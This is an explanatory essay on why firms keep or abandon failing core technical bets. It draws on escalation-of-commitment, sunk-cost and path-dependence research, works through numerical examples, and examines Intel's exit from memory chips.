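# How technology firms abandon or entrench a failing core technical bet

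## What is a core technical bet, and when is it failing?

A core technical bet is a choice of technical method that much else in a firm depends on and that is hard to reverse. Intel made one when it chose how to print the circuits of its 10-nanometre generation of chips. Tesla made one when it decided that its cars would drive themselves with cameras alone, without lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Several AI companies have bet on scaling, the view that more computing power and data, applied to broadly the present kind of model, will keep producing large gains. Firms drop some of these bets and keep others for years, and they often cannot tell at the time which course is right.

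Since the 1970s, management researchers have asked why people put more money into a failing course of action, usually starting from a 1976 study by the organisational psychologist Barry Staw. Economists have worked out when it is worth continuing an investment whose final cost is unknown. Scholars of technology policy, many of them following David Collingridge, have asked why a technology gets harder to change as it spreads.

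### Telling a bet from a project or a strategy

Most technical projects, even very large ones, are not core technical bets. A new payroll system can run years late and lose a lot of money without changing the firm's products, factories or hiring. A core technical bet also differs from a business strategy, which *A Formal Theory of Strategy* (Van den Steen, 2013) defines as the "smallest set of (core) choices to optimally guide the other choices" in an organisation. A strategy in that sense may not specify a technical method. A carmaker whose strategy is to sell self-driving cars still has to choose its sensors, and it can change them without changing the strategy. A technical bet and a strategy overlap when the choice of method guides a great many other choices.

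The first test of a core technical bet is how much the firm would have to redo if the method changed, including products, factories, supplier contracts and skills. In Van den Steen's model, the strategic choices are those with many strong links to other choices. Irreversibility alone does not make a choice more strategic and can even make it less so, which is a reason to look at dependence before cost. The model also helps explain why firms commit while the evidence is still limited. A "strategy bet" under very high uncertainty can be worthwhile when it matters a lot that everyone in the firm works in the same direction.

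Another test is how expensive the bet would be to reverse. Collingridge called the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision its "control cost". Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list the features he used to identify technologies with high control costs: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. A chip factory has all of them. But a firm can also be harmed by failing to invest in time. According to IESE Insight, the business school's magazine, Nokia invested too late in smartphones and had locked itself out of the market by the time the need for them was clear.

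Methods also differ in how long they take to show results. A company can try a new page layout on its website and drop it within a week, so a wrong choice does little harm. With a process node (a generation of chip manufacturing technology, such as Intel's 10-nanometre), years can pass between the choice and the first good evidence. Collingridge's "dilemma of control" describes this problem. Early on, people can still change a technology cheaply but don't know enough to justify it, and by the time they do, change has become slow and expensive. Collingridge was writing about harm to society, but a firm is in much the same position with its own method.

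### Sunk cost, escalation, entrenchment

A sunk cost is money, time or effort already spent that no later decision can recover. *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (Pindyck, 1992) gives nuclear plants and new drugs as examples, because the spending is so specific to one firm or industry that the firm cannot get its money back.

Escalation of commitment means putting more resources into a course of action after evidence that it is going badly. *Escalation Of Commitment In MIS Projects* (Desai and Chulkov, 2009), a review of research on computer projects, uses much the same definition and includes California's child-support computer system as a case. The state hired Lockheed Martin in 1992 under a three-year, $75.5 million contract. By 1995, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Cutting Your Losses*, the estimated cost of the unfinished system had reached $260 million. The state eventually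 cancelled it. Experiments have found that people are more willing to continue when a large sum has already been spent. Continuing can still be the right decision under this definition, and Desai and Chulkov devote half of their review to cases where it is.

De-escalation, by contrast, means cutting back, redirecting or ending such a course. It does not require cancelling the project. The automated baggage system at Denver's new airport fell 16 months behind schedule, and in August 1994 the mayor ordered a low-tech backup. *De-escalating Information Technology Projects* (Montealegre and Keil, 2000) divides the episode into four steps, in which managers recognise the problem, re-examine the earlier course, search for an alternative and carry out an exit.

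A bet is entrenched when contracts, staff, products and promises make it harder to reverse each year. The term "entrenchment" is Collingridge's, and Russell and Williams (2002), in *Glossary*, stress that supporting institutions, infrastructure and economic advantage reinforce one another. *Organizational Path Dependence* (Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch, 2009) describes how a firm gets there. At first the firm has a broad choice, though its habits and history already favour some options. Then a decision starts a self-reinforcing process that narrows the options. In the end the firm keeps reproducing one pattern even when better ones are available. The paper stresses that this last stage is possible but not fixed from the start.

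Sunk cost and entrenchment both push a firm to continue with a technical bet, but only entrenchment is a reason to continue. People often confuse the two.

### Four billion spent, two billion to go

Suppose a programme has spent 4 billion dollars. It needs 2 billion more, and it has a 30 percent chance of a payoff worth 5 billion. Leaving interest aside, the value of finishing, in billions, is

0.3 × 5 − 2 = 1.5 − 2 = −0.5.

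The firm should stop. The 4 billion is spent either way, so the firm ends up 4 billion down if it stops and, on average, 4.5 billion down if it finishes. The difference would still be half a billion if it had spent 400 million or 40 billion so far. Past spending can still change the other figures. If it produced knowledge that raises the chance of success to 45 percent, finishing is worth 0.25 billion more than stopping, on average. If only 1 billion of work remained, finishing would be right at the original odds, even if the firm should never have started the programme.

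Now change only the order of the spending. Suppose the firm can run a perfect test for 0.3 billion, one that reveals for certain whether the method works, and spends the other 1.7 billion only if it does. The total bill for a success is still 2 billion. Continuing is now worth

0.3 × (5 − 1.7) − 0.3 = 0.99 − 0.3 = +0.69.

The second plan is worth 1.19 billion more than the first because the firm keeps 1.7 billion in the seven cases out of ten where the test fails. The method needs a 40 percent chance of success to be worth finishing under the first plan, but only about 9 percent under the second. The second plan is an example of staged funding, in which a firm releases money in steps that each depend on a test result. Pindyck gives a smaller example. A first phase costs 1 dollar and has an even chance of finishing a project that pays 2.80 dollars. Otherwise, finishing takes a second phase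 that costs 4 dollars. The expected cost of finishing is 3 dollars, so by the usual calculation the project loses 20 cents. A firm that abandons the project rather than pay for the second phase gains 40 cents on average.

Paying for a risky programme in instalments limits the loss only if the firm really would stop. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, make this their main objection to managers who use the instalments to justify such a programme. Adner and Levinthal report that managers at one high-technology company spoke of a "death row" of projects that the firm had formally marked for termination but that kept getting reprieves.

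In the example, suppose the test never fails a sound method but passes a share *f* of the bad ones. Continuing is then worth 0.69 − 1.19*f*, which falls to zero at an *f* of about 0.58 and is back to −0.5 at *f* = 1, where every bad method passes. A firm that has an excellent test but ignores six in ten bad results is in the same position as a firm whose test passes six in ten bad methods, and it would do better to stop today.

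Entrenchment affects the calculation differently from sunk cost. If contracts oblige the firm to pay 0.6 billion in penalties for cancelling, finishing is slightly cheaper, at 0.5 billion. The 4 billion is already spent whatever the firm does, but it can still avoid the penalty by finishing. An entrenched firm may therefore be right to continue with a method it would never choose again, though it may have entrenched itself by signing those contracts.

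### Four states that look alike from outside

"Failing" covers several conditions, and they call for different responses.

A bet may be late but sound, meaning that the method will work at roughly the planned cost and the firm loses mainly the income it would have earned during the delay. At an interest rate of 10 percent, a two-year delay reduces the value of a 5 billion payoff to about 4.1 billion. That loss is substantial but seldom reason enough to abandon the bet.

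A bet may be technically sound but too expensive. If the remaining work costs 6 billion and the payoff is 5 billion, finishing it loses 1 billion even if success is certain. A rival method may also have overtaken the bet. Everything works and is on budget, but the payoff has shrunk from 5 billion to 1.5 billion because customers can buy something better. The team may have done nothing wrong, and the problem will not show up in its test results.

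Finally, the method may be impossible, in which case the chance of success is zero and no budget will raise it.

In all four, an outsider sees the firm miss a deadline and ask for more money while an executive expresses confidence. Insiders have better information, but their advantage is smaller than one might think. Adner and Levinthal point out that a firm can prove a method works by making it work, but a missed milestone proves only that this team did not get there with this much time and money. Such results, they write, "are not impossibility theorems". Without a physical limit or a mathematical proof, a firm can rarely establish that a method is impossible, and a board that waits to establish this before stopping will wait a long time. The board can get much better evidence about cost and rivals.

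More spending does not always produce that evidence. Pindyck separates technical uncertainty, about how much work a project will take, from uncertainty about outside costs such as wages, materials and regulation. Only doing the work resolves technical uncertainty, so a firm whose engineers cannot yet say how hard the problem is gains nothing by waiting. Outside costs change whether or not the firm spends, so a firm whose method is too expensive because one material is scarce may do well to pause. In Pindyck's example, a project pays $3.20 and costs $3 now, but next year it will cost either $2 or $4 with equal probability. Investing today earns 20 cents. Waiting, and investing only if the cost falls, earns 60 cents on average.

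Ambiguity of this sort seems to encourage escalation by itself. In the laboratory experiment in *The effects of feedback equivocality on escalation of commitment*, subjects decided repeatedly how much money to put into marketing a software product. Some first got clear feedback and others ambiguous feedback, then everyone got bad news. Only those who had started with ambiguous feedback raised their spending, and they raised it less if the experimenters had given them a standard for judging the feedback. Boards with billions at stake are very different from laboratory subjects, but they mostly get ambiguous feedback. A run of missed milestones is better evidence that a bet is failing than a single miss, provided that each milestone tested something.

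### What firms promise in public

The public evidence about a bet consists largely of promises, and a single announcement can promise both a date and a method. For example, a carmaker might announce camera-only self-driving by next summer. If it misses the deadline, it has broken its promise about the date, but the delay doesn't show whether cameras are enough. If it delivers on time after quietly adding lidar, customers have what they wanted, but the carmaker has abandoned its bet on cameras alone.

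Promises about method probably entrench a firm more than promises about dates. Dates often slip in these industries, and a firm can announce a new one. But customers buy, engineers take jobs and suppliers build plants because a firm has promised a particular method, so they all have something to lose if it changes. Russell and Williams describe a "promise-requirement cycle", in which developers and future users match a vision of the technology to the users' expectations. After that, changing the method disappoints people who have planned around it.

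A promise to stop under stated conditions is rarer. It is a stopping rule that outsiders can read, a condition written down in advance under which a project ends or changes method. For instance, an AI company might promise to stop training a model if tests find a certain dangerous ability. To keep such a promise, the firm has to give something up, usually when the people running the project are most hopeful. Adner and Levinthal observe that where nothing outside the firm fixes an end date, managers begin to negotiate over the criteria for ending. They also concede that rigid criteria have a drawback, because failed projects produce useful discoveries that a strict rule leaves unused. In the numerical example above, however, the firm's willingness to stop is enough to turn a loss of 0.5 billion into a gain of 0.69 billion.

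### The trap of hindsight

Famous cases are a biased sample of these decisions because they were chosen for how they ended. According to research by Jerker Denrell, reported by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004), risky strategies tend to end very well or very badly. Firms that do badly close or change course, and the record of what they tried is lost, so among the firms left to study, risk-taking appears to go with success. The literature on escalation has the opposite bias because it draws on projects that became known for going wrong, such as Denver's baggage system and California's child-support system.

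If a hundred firms in the position of the worked example all finished their programmes without testing first, about thirty would collect 5 billion for the last 2 billion they spent, and their chief executives would be praised for persistence. About seventy would lose the 2 billion and be cited as examples of escalation. All hundred would have made the same bad decision on the same evidence. If they had paid for the test first, they would have decided well, even though about seventy would then have a cancelled programme and a further 0.3 billion loss to explain.

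In *The Dynamics of Escalation Phenomenon*, Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues (1988) built a simulation in which spending continues past the point where benefits equal costs, although nobody in the model makes a decision error. Desai and Chulkov describe another way sensible conduct can look like stubbornness. A firm that will keep only the best of several technologies often does well to explore the risky, high-reward one before the safe one, since otherwise it may never learn what the risky one could do. Such a firm will deliberately continue despite a good deal of bad news.

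The fair way to judge a decision is by what the firm knew, or could easily have found out, in the month it decided. That is hard to reconstruct because the outcome changes how the people involved remember their doubts or confidence. Bets that are still open are easier to judge in this one respect. Nobody knew in December 2026 how Tesla's reliance on cameras or the AI companies' reliance on scaling would turn out, so hindsight could not yet affect how people interpreted the evidence.

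## Why do organizations keep backing a course that is going badly?

A firm that compared only the remaining cost with the likely payoff would stop many failing programmes early. Firms often carry on instead, and researchers have never agreed on one reason. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) reviews more than 35 years of research, with several rival theories and a long list of proposed causes. Some causes are errors of judgement, others are good reasons for the person deciding, and a few are good reasons for the firm as well.

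### Defending one's own choice

People who have chosen a course may put more into it after bad results to show that their first decision was right, a motive psychologists call self-justification. Staw tested this explanation in a 1976 experiment in which 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois made financial decisions for an imaginary company. Some began by giving 10 million dollars to one of its two divisions, consumer products or industrial products. The rest read that another officer had already made that choice. All the students then saw five years of results, which showed either that the funded division had recovered while the other declined, or the opposite. Each student then divided another 20 million dollars between the divisions.

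The students gave the most money to a failing division when they had chosen it themselves. Being responsible for the first choice raised the amount they gave the second time by about half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.49), and bad results raised it by slightly more (*d* = 0.55). The effect of bad results is surprising, because a poor record seems like a reason to give a division less.

Replications of Staw's experiment have had mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) followed the procedure closely with 400 people recruited online. Participants who had picked the failing division gave it $8.41 million on average, less than half of the new money, against $6.99 million from participants who had inherited it. This difference agrees with Staw's findings. But both groups gave less after bad results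 than after good ones, and having made the choice mattered more after good results ($11.49 million against $9.02 million).

Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in Economics and Business Review (2021), reported a clearer failure to replicate Staw's result. Among 365 Polish speakers, responsibility for the first choice made no detectable difference, and participants gave more to a division that was doing well. With that sample, the study had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect about half the size of Staw's. However, it omitted Staw's request that students who chose a division briefly justify their choice. A defender of self-justification could argue that this is the step that makes people feel committed. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the Polish study as a failure and a 2022 study by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt as mixed.

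The original result also has a simpler reading. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey point out in *Preference-based escalation* that people who choose an option usually prefer it, while a group that had no say includes both people who like that option and people who would have picked the other. Suppose everyone gives 12 million to the division they prefer and 8 million to the other, whatever the results. The choosers then give the division they chose 12 million on average, and the others, if evenly split, give it 10 million, though nobody is protecting their pride. In a company, too, the engineers who proposed a method are usually the ones who believed in it most, and they may keep asking for money because they still believe in it.

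### Money already spent

People can be reluctant to waste money even when they have no decision to defend. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) asked 48 students to imagine that they ran an airline company and had invested 10 million dollars in a plane that conventional radar could not detect. The project was 90 percent complete when a rival began selling a plane that also evaded radar and was much faster and more economical. Forty-one students said the company should spend the last 10 percent of the research money to finish its plane. Another 60 students read that an employee had just suggested spending the last 1 million dollars of research funds on such a plane, when the rival's plane was already on the market. Only ten of them supported the suggestion.

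Arkes and Blumer worried that a plane costing $1 million might sound shoddy, so they reran the story in which no money had yet been spent, this time with a cost of $10 million. Again, 10 of 60 students agreed to fund the plane. This doesn't quite settle whether past spending swayed the students in the other story, because they could get a $10 million plane for about $1 million more. Neither version of the story without past spending offered such a bargain. A student who thought an inferior plane might still earn a few million had a sound reason to finish it.

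Arkes and Blumer asked other students to rate the plane's chance of financial success. The average rating was 41 out of 100 if the company had already paid for most of the plane and 34 if it had not. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the optimism caused the decision to continue or followed from it. Either way, a board that asks a project's own team for a frank forecast may get an inflated one that the team believes.

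Another of their questions is closer to the choice a firm faces when a better method appears. A printing company has just spent 200,000 dollars on either new trucks or a new press. A week later, a bankrupt competitor offers it a press for 10,000 dollars that is 50 percent faster than the one it has and costs about half as much to run. When the company had bought trucks, 49 of 64 students took the offer, but when it had bought a press, only 43 of 81 did, although the improvement on offer was proportionally the same. Some of those who refused said they already had a good, new press that had cost a lot of money. Buying the better one would have made the earlier purchase look like a waste.

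Arkes and Blumer also ran a field test at the Ohio University theatre. They randomly assigned season-ticket buyers to pay the full 15 dollars or to get 2 or 7 dollars off. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets each, against 3.32 and 3.29 for the two discount groups. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly. The early difference is hard to explain without sunk cost, because the prices were assigned at random. But the effect was small and faded after about six months. The 2-dollar discount also had about the same effect as the 7-dollar one, which doesn't fit well with the idea that people respond to how much they have spent.

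The effect also appears outside these studies. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell had people earn a lottery by doing real work and then offered them a better one in exchange, and 23 percent kept the worse lottery. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* repeated three scenario studies that Arkes published in 1996 and reproduced two of the three effects. Results are less consistent when people make real choices. Białek and colleagues cite work by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral in which the same participants showed the usual effect in hypothetical scenarios and the reverse in a behavioural task.

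*A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* (Wang and Keil, 2007) pooled 20 sunk-cost experiments and found a large average effect, which was stronger when the hypothetical project involved information technology. One plausible reason is that progress on software is hard to see, so people judge it by the money spent. If so, the finding should extend to other technologies whose progress is hard to inspect, including a new chip process or a large AI model. However, pooling does not remove a flaw that the experiments share, and an average over many scenarios like the plane question would still not separate the effect of money spent from the effect of work remaining.

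Knowing about the sunk cost effect may not do much to prevent it. Arkes and Blumer asked students to choose between a 100 dollar ski trip and a 50 dollar one that fell on the same weekend. The students had already paid for both and expected to enjoy the 50 dollar trip more. About a third chose the more expensive trip, and the share was nearly the same among economics students who had just studied sunk costs.

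### Gambling to win back a loss

Arkes and Blumer explain their results with prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses. Loss aversion, in the narrow sense, means that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. Escalation depends instead on each further loss hurting less than the one before. Someone who is already far behind would feel only a little worse after losing again, but much better after winning the money back.

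Take the programme from the earlier worked example, with 4 billion spent, 2 billion to go and a possible payoff of 5 billion, but give it a 35 percent chance of success. Finishing loses a quarter of a billion on average, so the firm should stop. Now suppose, for illustration, that the pain of a loss grows with its square root. A manager who still counts from before the first dollar went out sees a certain loss of 4 billion if the firm stops, which feels like √4 = 2. If it goes on, the total loss will be 6 billion or 1 billion, which on average feels like

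0.65 × √6 + 0.35 × √1 ≈ 1.59 + 0.35 = 1.94.

The manager therefore prefers to go on. A newcomer who counts from today sees a 65 percent chance of losing 2 billion and a 35 percent chance of gaining 3 billion, and turns it down. If the chance of success is the original 30 percent, the manager's figure for going on rises to 2.01 and the manager stops too. With this curve, at least, the wish to win back a loss changes close decisions but not worse ones. Prospect theory gives a further reason to go on, since people give extra weight to certain outcomes and stopping makes the loss certain.

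Pride and loss aversion predict different behavior from a manager who inherits a failing project. If people escalate to justify their own decisions, the new manager should feel no urge to continue. If they escalate to win back a loss, a new manager who accepts the old starting point should feel that urge too. Arkes and Blumer tested something close to this by changing the plane story so that it was about a fictional "Acme Airline Company" rather than the student. Thirty-seven of 58 students said that Acme should finish its plane, while 2 of another 37 said that it should start one. More students had agreed to finish the plane when they were cast as president (41 of 48), so being in charge probably adds something, but most of the gap between finishing and starting remained. Varying personal involvement in the ski-trip question made no difference.

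### Nearly finished

In *Why Software Projects Escalate*, Keil, Mann and Rai (2000) surveyed information-systems auditors about real projects, including ones that had not escalated, which few other field studies do. Their results suggest that between 30 and 40 percent of information-system projects escalate to some degree, and the auditors rated those projects worse on budget, schedule and performance. Measures from four theories helped distinguish the projects that escalated from those that did not. Three were based on self-justification, prospect theory, and conflicts of interest between managers and owners. The fourth, nearness to completion, worked best, classifying more than 70 percent of each kind correctly.

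This "completion effect" is part of a theory that the pull of a goal grows as people get closer to it, until it outweighs the reasons to withdraw. It may also explain some of what the plane question seemed to show about sunk cost. Desai and Chulkov cite a 1993 study by Conlon and Garland suggesting that nearness to the goal affects escalation more than the money already spent does.

Continuing a nearly finished project often makes sense because it needs little more money. But managers rarely know how close they are to finishing. A road crew can measure how much asphalt is left to lay, while a team developing a new chip process may solve nine problems out of ten and find that the last one takes longer than the other nine together. "Ninety percent complete" is then a guess by the people who most want to finish. The survey also relied on auditors' memories, and some auditors may have remembered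 a project as nearly finished because its managers kept describing it that way.

### What stopping costs the manager

A manager may also keep a failing project going because continuing can be "rational for the manager, but not for the firm", as Desai and Chulkov put it. Economists call this an agency problem. It can arise when owners delegate decisions to a manager who knows more than they do and has different interests.

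Suppose the manager of the programme above privately knows that it has only a 10 percent chance of success, so finishing it would cost the firm 1.5 billion on average. A manager who stops it admits a mistake today, and owners who cannot see the evidence may conclude that the manager chose badly. A manager who carries on has a 10 percent chance of looking right, and otherwise suffers the same damage some years later, perhaps after moving to another job. The manager will therefore continue unless doing so carries a personal penalty. A bonus that depends only on the project's outcome strengthens the incentive to continue, because any candid report lowers it.

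In a 1993 laboratory experiment, Harrison and Harrell led some participants to believe that they had private information about a project's chances and that ending the project would damage their reputation. Those participants were more likely to continue a failing project. This result probably transfers to firms better than Staw's does, because almost every senior engineering job involves both private knowledge and a reputation at risk.

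People also persist to protect their reputations and relationships, especially when others have invested too. Mattei (2026) found this in three preregistered studies, reported in *Social and Reputational Drivers of Sunk-Cost Sensitivity in Individual and Collective Decision-Making*, and found that escalation fades when the audience or the obligation disappears. Mattei also found that voters reward decision makers who stay committed. People in business seem to have a similar preference. Staw and Ross reported in 1980 that, of the groups they studied, practising administrators and business students most strongly expected leaders to be consistent. If boards share that expectation, a chief executive who drops a method may lose standing even when dropping it is right.

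### Bad news, contracts and official reasons

Large organizations can also escalate their commitment to a failing project without anyone deciding to. Keil and colleagues describe a "mum effect", in which people who know that a project is in trouble hide it from their superiors, and a "deaf effect", in which superiors hear the bad news but ignore or discount it. By their definition, a project can escalate even if the person with the power to stop it never learns that anything is wrong. In that case, neither sunk costs nor a wish to defend a mistake explains that person's failure to stop it.

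Even a firm that recognises the problem may act slowly, because many departments have to agree to change budgets, jobs and schedules at once. Cancellation penalties in contracts also raise the cost of stopping, as the earlier example of a 0.6 billion penalty showed. Some promoters deliberately create commitments that make a project hard to stop. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who hoped to get new plants under construction before opponents could challenge the licences. By the time they could, the executive said, "we'll have a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground".

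People can also use sunk cost to persuade others, whatever their own motives. In November 1981, opponents in the US Congress wanted to end the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, a canal project on which the government had already spent $1.1 billion. Senator Denton told colleagues that stopping would mishandle taxpayers' money. Arkes and Blumer accept that Denton and other supporters may have had different motives, but note that the senators evidently expected the argument to persuade.

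*Rethinking Project Escalation* (Berente, Salge and colleagues, 2022) re-analysed 15 published cases of large information systems in escalation situations to study which reasons count as legitimate at each stage of a project. Before approval, decision makers argued mostly from innovation and the expected return on investment. After approval, they talked more about costs, technical constraints and managerial concerns. Suppose a board approves a new manufacturing method because it promises a lead over competitors. Three years later the lead has gone, but the board is discussing only the schedule and the products that already depend on the method. It can make sensible decisions about both without asking whether the original reason still holds. In the 15 cases, managerial arguments did most to reduce commitment, and outside scrutiny and changes of leadership could help to trigger this.

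### Good reasons to continue

McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, argue that it is rational in many situations to let sunk costs affect a decision, although economists usually teach that they never should. Past spending can provide information about a project, affect a reputation worth having, and leave a firm with too little money or time for anything else.

Information can point either way. Suppose a firm has spent 4 billion on a method without success. In one version of the story, engineers know that the method works and that it will cost between 1 and 5 billion in total, with each whole number equally likely. At the start, the first billion had a 1 in 5 chance of finishing the job. After 4 billion without success, the next billion is certain to finish it. In the other version, engineers do not know whether the method works at all. They think it has an even chance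 of being workable, and if it is, each billion has a 25 percent chance of success. At the start, the first billion has a 12.5 percent chance of success. After four failures the chance that the method is workable has fallen to

0.5 × 0.75⁴ / (0.5 × 0.75⁴ + 0.5) ≈ 0.24,

and the next billion has only a 6 percent chance. The same 4 billion is a reason to continue in one case and a reason to stop in the other. Which case a firm is in depends on whether its engineers doubt the length of the road or the existence of the destination, and they should say which before the money goes out.

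Past spending can also be useful evidence when nobody remembers why a project began. Baliga and Ely, in *Mnemonomics*, model an investor who forgets some of the original reasons. A large past investment suggests that those reasons were good, which justifies being keener to finish. In their experiment, participants leaned towards finishing projects with high sunk costs when the experimenters limited their memory, and leaned against finishing them otherwise. Firms forget in much the same way as engineers leave during a ten-year programme. A firm that writes down why it chose a method has less need to infer the reasons from how much it has spent.

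A simpler reason to persist is that money and time are limited. If a firm had 6 billion for a new technology and has spent 4 billion, it cannot afford a rival method that costs 5 billion, even if that method would have been the better choice at the outset. A reputation for finishing what it starts also helps a firm persuade suppliers and customers to commit to its method, which benefits the owners as well as the manager.

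Sometimes a firm cannot rank two methods because each is better at something different. Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie, whose paper IESE summarises, argue that people in that position can reasonably stick with what they chose, because this keeps their later decisions consistent. A firm that switched whenever the other method looked slightly better would pay for both without finishing either.

Desai and Chulkov doubt that as many as 40 percent of computer projects can involve irrational errors. Their objection is fair to anyone who treats every continued project as a mistake, but it is weaker against the survey that produced the figure, because Keil and colleagues were looking for cases in which a trained auditor judged the escalation unwarranted. However, auditors are paid to find fault, and these auditors knew the outcome when they made their judgments.

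### From a short scenario to a chip factory

Meyer (2012), in *Early termination of failing projects*, notes that experiments in this field usually describe a simple project at one point in time. A process node or a self-driving system, by contrast, involves hundreds of linked decisions made by different people over several years. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester moved closer to practice by running two experiments with innovation managers instead of students. They found that managers who had once persisted too long escalated differently on a later project from those who had once quit too early, which complicates the usual assumption that everyone starts with the same bias. Desai and Chulkov report experimental evidence that professional experience and strongly negative feedback may weaken the sunk cost effect.

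Self-justification is the hardest psychological mechanism to apply to a firm-wide bet. Its founding experiment has not replicated reliably, and the person who made the original choice may leave long before the outcome is clear. The sunk cost effect is easier to demonstrate, but the cleanest field evidence involves only a few theatre tickets over six months. It could still matter in a long programme because each year's budget adds new spending that nobody wants to waste. Under prospect theory, it should matter most when the decision is close, as it often is while a method is still unproven.

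The findings about information and incentives apply more reliably to technology firms, although psychologists have run far fewer experiments on them. Any firm that makes a large technical bet has specialists who know more than its directors, and people whose careers depend on the result. The effect of nearness to completion also applies, but the firm has to estimate how close it is, and that estimate usually comes from the team. Outsiders can also look for information and incentive problems more easily than for pride. A journalist or a shareholder can sometimes find out who reports the test results and how the firm pays its project leaders, but cannot measure how badly a chief executive wants to have been right.

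The field cases, including the 15 systems that Berente and colleagues studied, suffer from the selection bias described earlier. Without a matching set of projects that recovered, nobody can say how often the same pressures keep a sound but late project going through a bad year. Keil and colleagues did have a comparison group, but it consisted of computer systems that firms mostly bought or built for their own use. A chipmaker that cancels its manufacturing process may have nothing to make until a replacement is ready, so it may need to continue for a reason that didn't apply to those systems.

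## Why did Intel leave memory chips but stay with Itanium?

Intel had another business to fall back on when it gave up memory chips in 1985. It also had one throughout the Itanium years, but it kept shipping that server processor, which sold far below forecast, until July 2021. Comparing two decisions by one firm holds some factors constant, including its engineering traditions and its preference for high profit margins. The leadership also overlapped, since Andy Grove, who took Intel out of memory with Gordon Moore, was chief executive when Intel and Hewlett-Packard (HP) began designing Itanium together in 1994.

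Memory was a product line rather than a technical method. But many people at Intel believed the company learned to make all its chips by making memory, so they thought much more was at stake than one product.

### How memory lost its factories

Intel introduced dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the chips that hold a computer's working data, in 1970 and soon led the market. By the end of the decade it had about a dozen competitors. In his 1996 memoir, *Only the Paranoid Survive*, quoted by the business website Commoncog, Grove recalls that different firms won successive rounds of competition while "Intel still stood for memories". Intel eventually became a minor DRAM supplier. Its share of sales fell from 83 percent to 1.3 percent, according to a podcast episode about Grove, Metacast's *Outliers*, while the chip-design software maker Cadence puts the share at 4 to 5 percent through 1984.

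In a 1994 study, *Fading Memories*, Robert Burgelman of Stanford's business school traced much of Intel's exit from memory chips to a rule for allocating factory space. Factories print chips on silicon discs called wafers, and when orders exceeded capacity, Intel's planners gave priority to the products that earned the most per wafer. *EE 292P* (2026), a set of notes from a Stanford class on Burgelman's research, gives the rule as "maximize margin per wafer start".

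Suppose a factory starts 10,000 wafers a month, and a wafer of memory earns 200 dollars while a wafer of microprocessors earns 1,000. If customers order 2,000 wafers of microprocessors, memory gets the other 8,000 and the factory earns 3.6 million dollars. Once microprocessor orders reach 9,000 wafers, the factory earns 9.2 million dollars, and memory has fallen to 1,000 wafers without anyone deciding to leave the business. Falling volume also tends to raise the cost of each memory chip, which lowers its margin and leads planners to give memory even less capacity.

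Burgelman found that only one of Intel's eight factories was still making DRAM by the time top management decided to leave the business. Middle managers had also chosen a new manufacturing process that suited microprocessors better than memory, which left top management with fewer options. In 1984, DRAM brought in about 80 million dollars of Intel's 1.62 billion in sales, or 5 percent, and it consistently lost money. Burgelman's teaching case *Intel Corporation (A) The DRAM Decision* (2005) dates the formal decision to the end of 1984, when logic chips such as microprocessors had already replaced memory as the core business.

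But the rule covered factories, not laboratories. Intel's engineers developed a one-megabit DRAM chip while the company's sales shrank. In November 1984 Moore and Grove decided not to produce the chip, and a year later they announced that Intel would stop supplying DRAM.

Intel's heaviest losses came after the November decision to leave DRAM. Rumelt, in *Intel's Fall From Grace*, reports earnings of one cent a share in 1985 and a loss of 173 million dollars in 1986. By then, Intel's DRAM business was too small to account for most of that. Japanese firms had cut the price of EPROMs, another kind of memory chip and Intel's best earner, by 90 percent in nine months, and the personal computer market had shrunk. Rumelt adds that a profitable and growing microprocessor business made it easier to leave DRAM. Leaving was still a risk, because microprocessors were only about a third of Intel's sales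 and a Japanese rival, NEC, was selling its own versions cheaply.

### The conversation with Moore

Grove's memoir, quoted by the leadership blog Rise With Drew, gives a more dramatic version. In the summer of 1985 he asked Moore what a new chief executive would do if the board threw them both out. Moore answered, "They would get us out of memories." Grove then asked why the two of them should not walk out the door, come back in and do it themselves.

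The question works because it removes the past from the decision. Like the newcomer in the earlier example, Grove and Moore considered only future results, while still using what they knew about the company. They also stopped needing to defend their earlier choices, at least during that conversation.

Their colleagues took longer to persuade. SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry site, says staff were emotionally attached to the device that had made the company successful. Engineers also used memory chips to perfect each new manufacturing process, because the chips were uniform and Intel made them in large numbers, and many believed that microprocessors would suffer without them. The sales force wanted a full range of products to offer. Grove recalls putting a new manager in charge of memory with orders to get out, then letting that manager talk him into more research on a product Intel had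 no plans to sell. When Intel told its customers it was leaving memory, some remarked that the decision had taken a long time.

Intel had been receiving bad news about memory chips for years. According to Stanford GSB (1996), in an account of Burgelman and Grove's joint work, the first hints that Intel should leave the business came from managers returning from Japan, who felt that people there now derided them. The head of Intel's Tokyo sales office kept warning that Japanese factories produced a higher share of working chips. "Nobody believed him, including me," Eugene Flath, who ran component production, said later. Escalation researchers call this the "deaf effect." It did less damage than it might have because the planners only had to compare margins, which did not require believing the warnings.

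Burgelman and Grove differ over who made the decision and when. In Grove's memoir, the exit starts with his conversation with Moore in mid-1985, and the two then spend about a year persuading the rest of the company. In Burgelman's account, planners and middle managers had carried out most of the exit before their superiors recognised it. The dates support Burgelman, since Moore and Grove had turned down the one-megabit chip more than six months before they talked. That decision is hard to reconcile with Grove's recollection of approving more memory research afterwards, unless some development work continued. Burgelman's interviews also took place after the event (his field research began in 1988), but the share of factories making DRAM does not depend on recollection.

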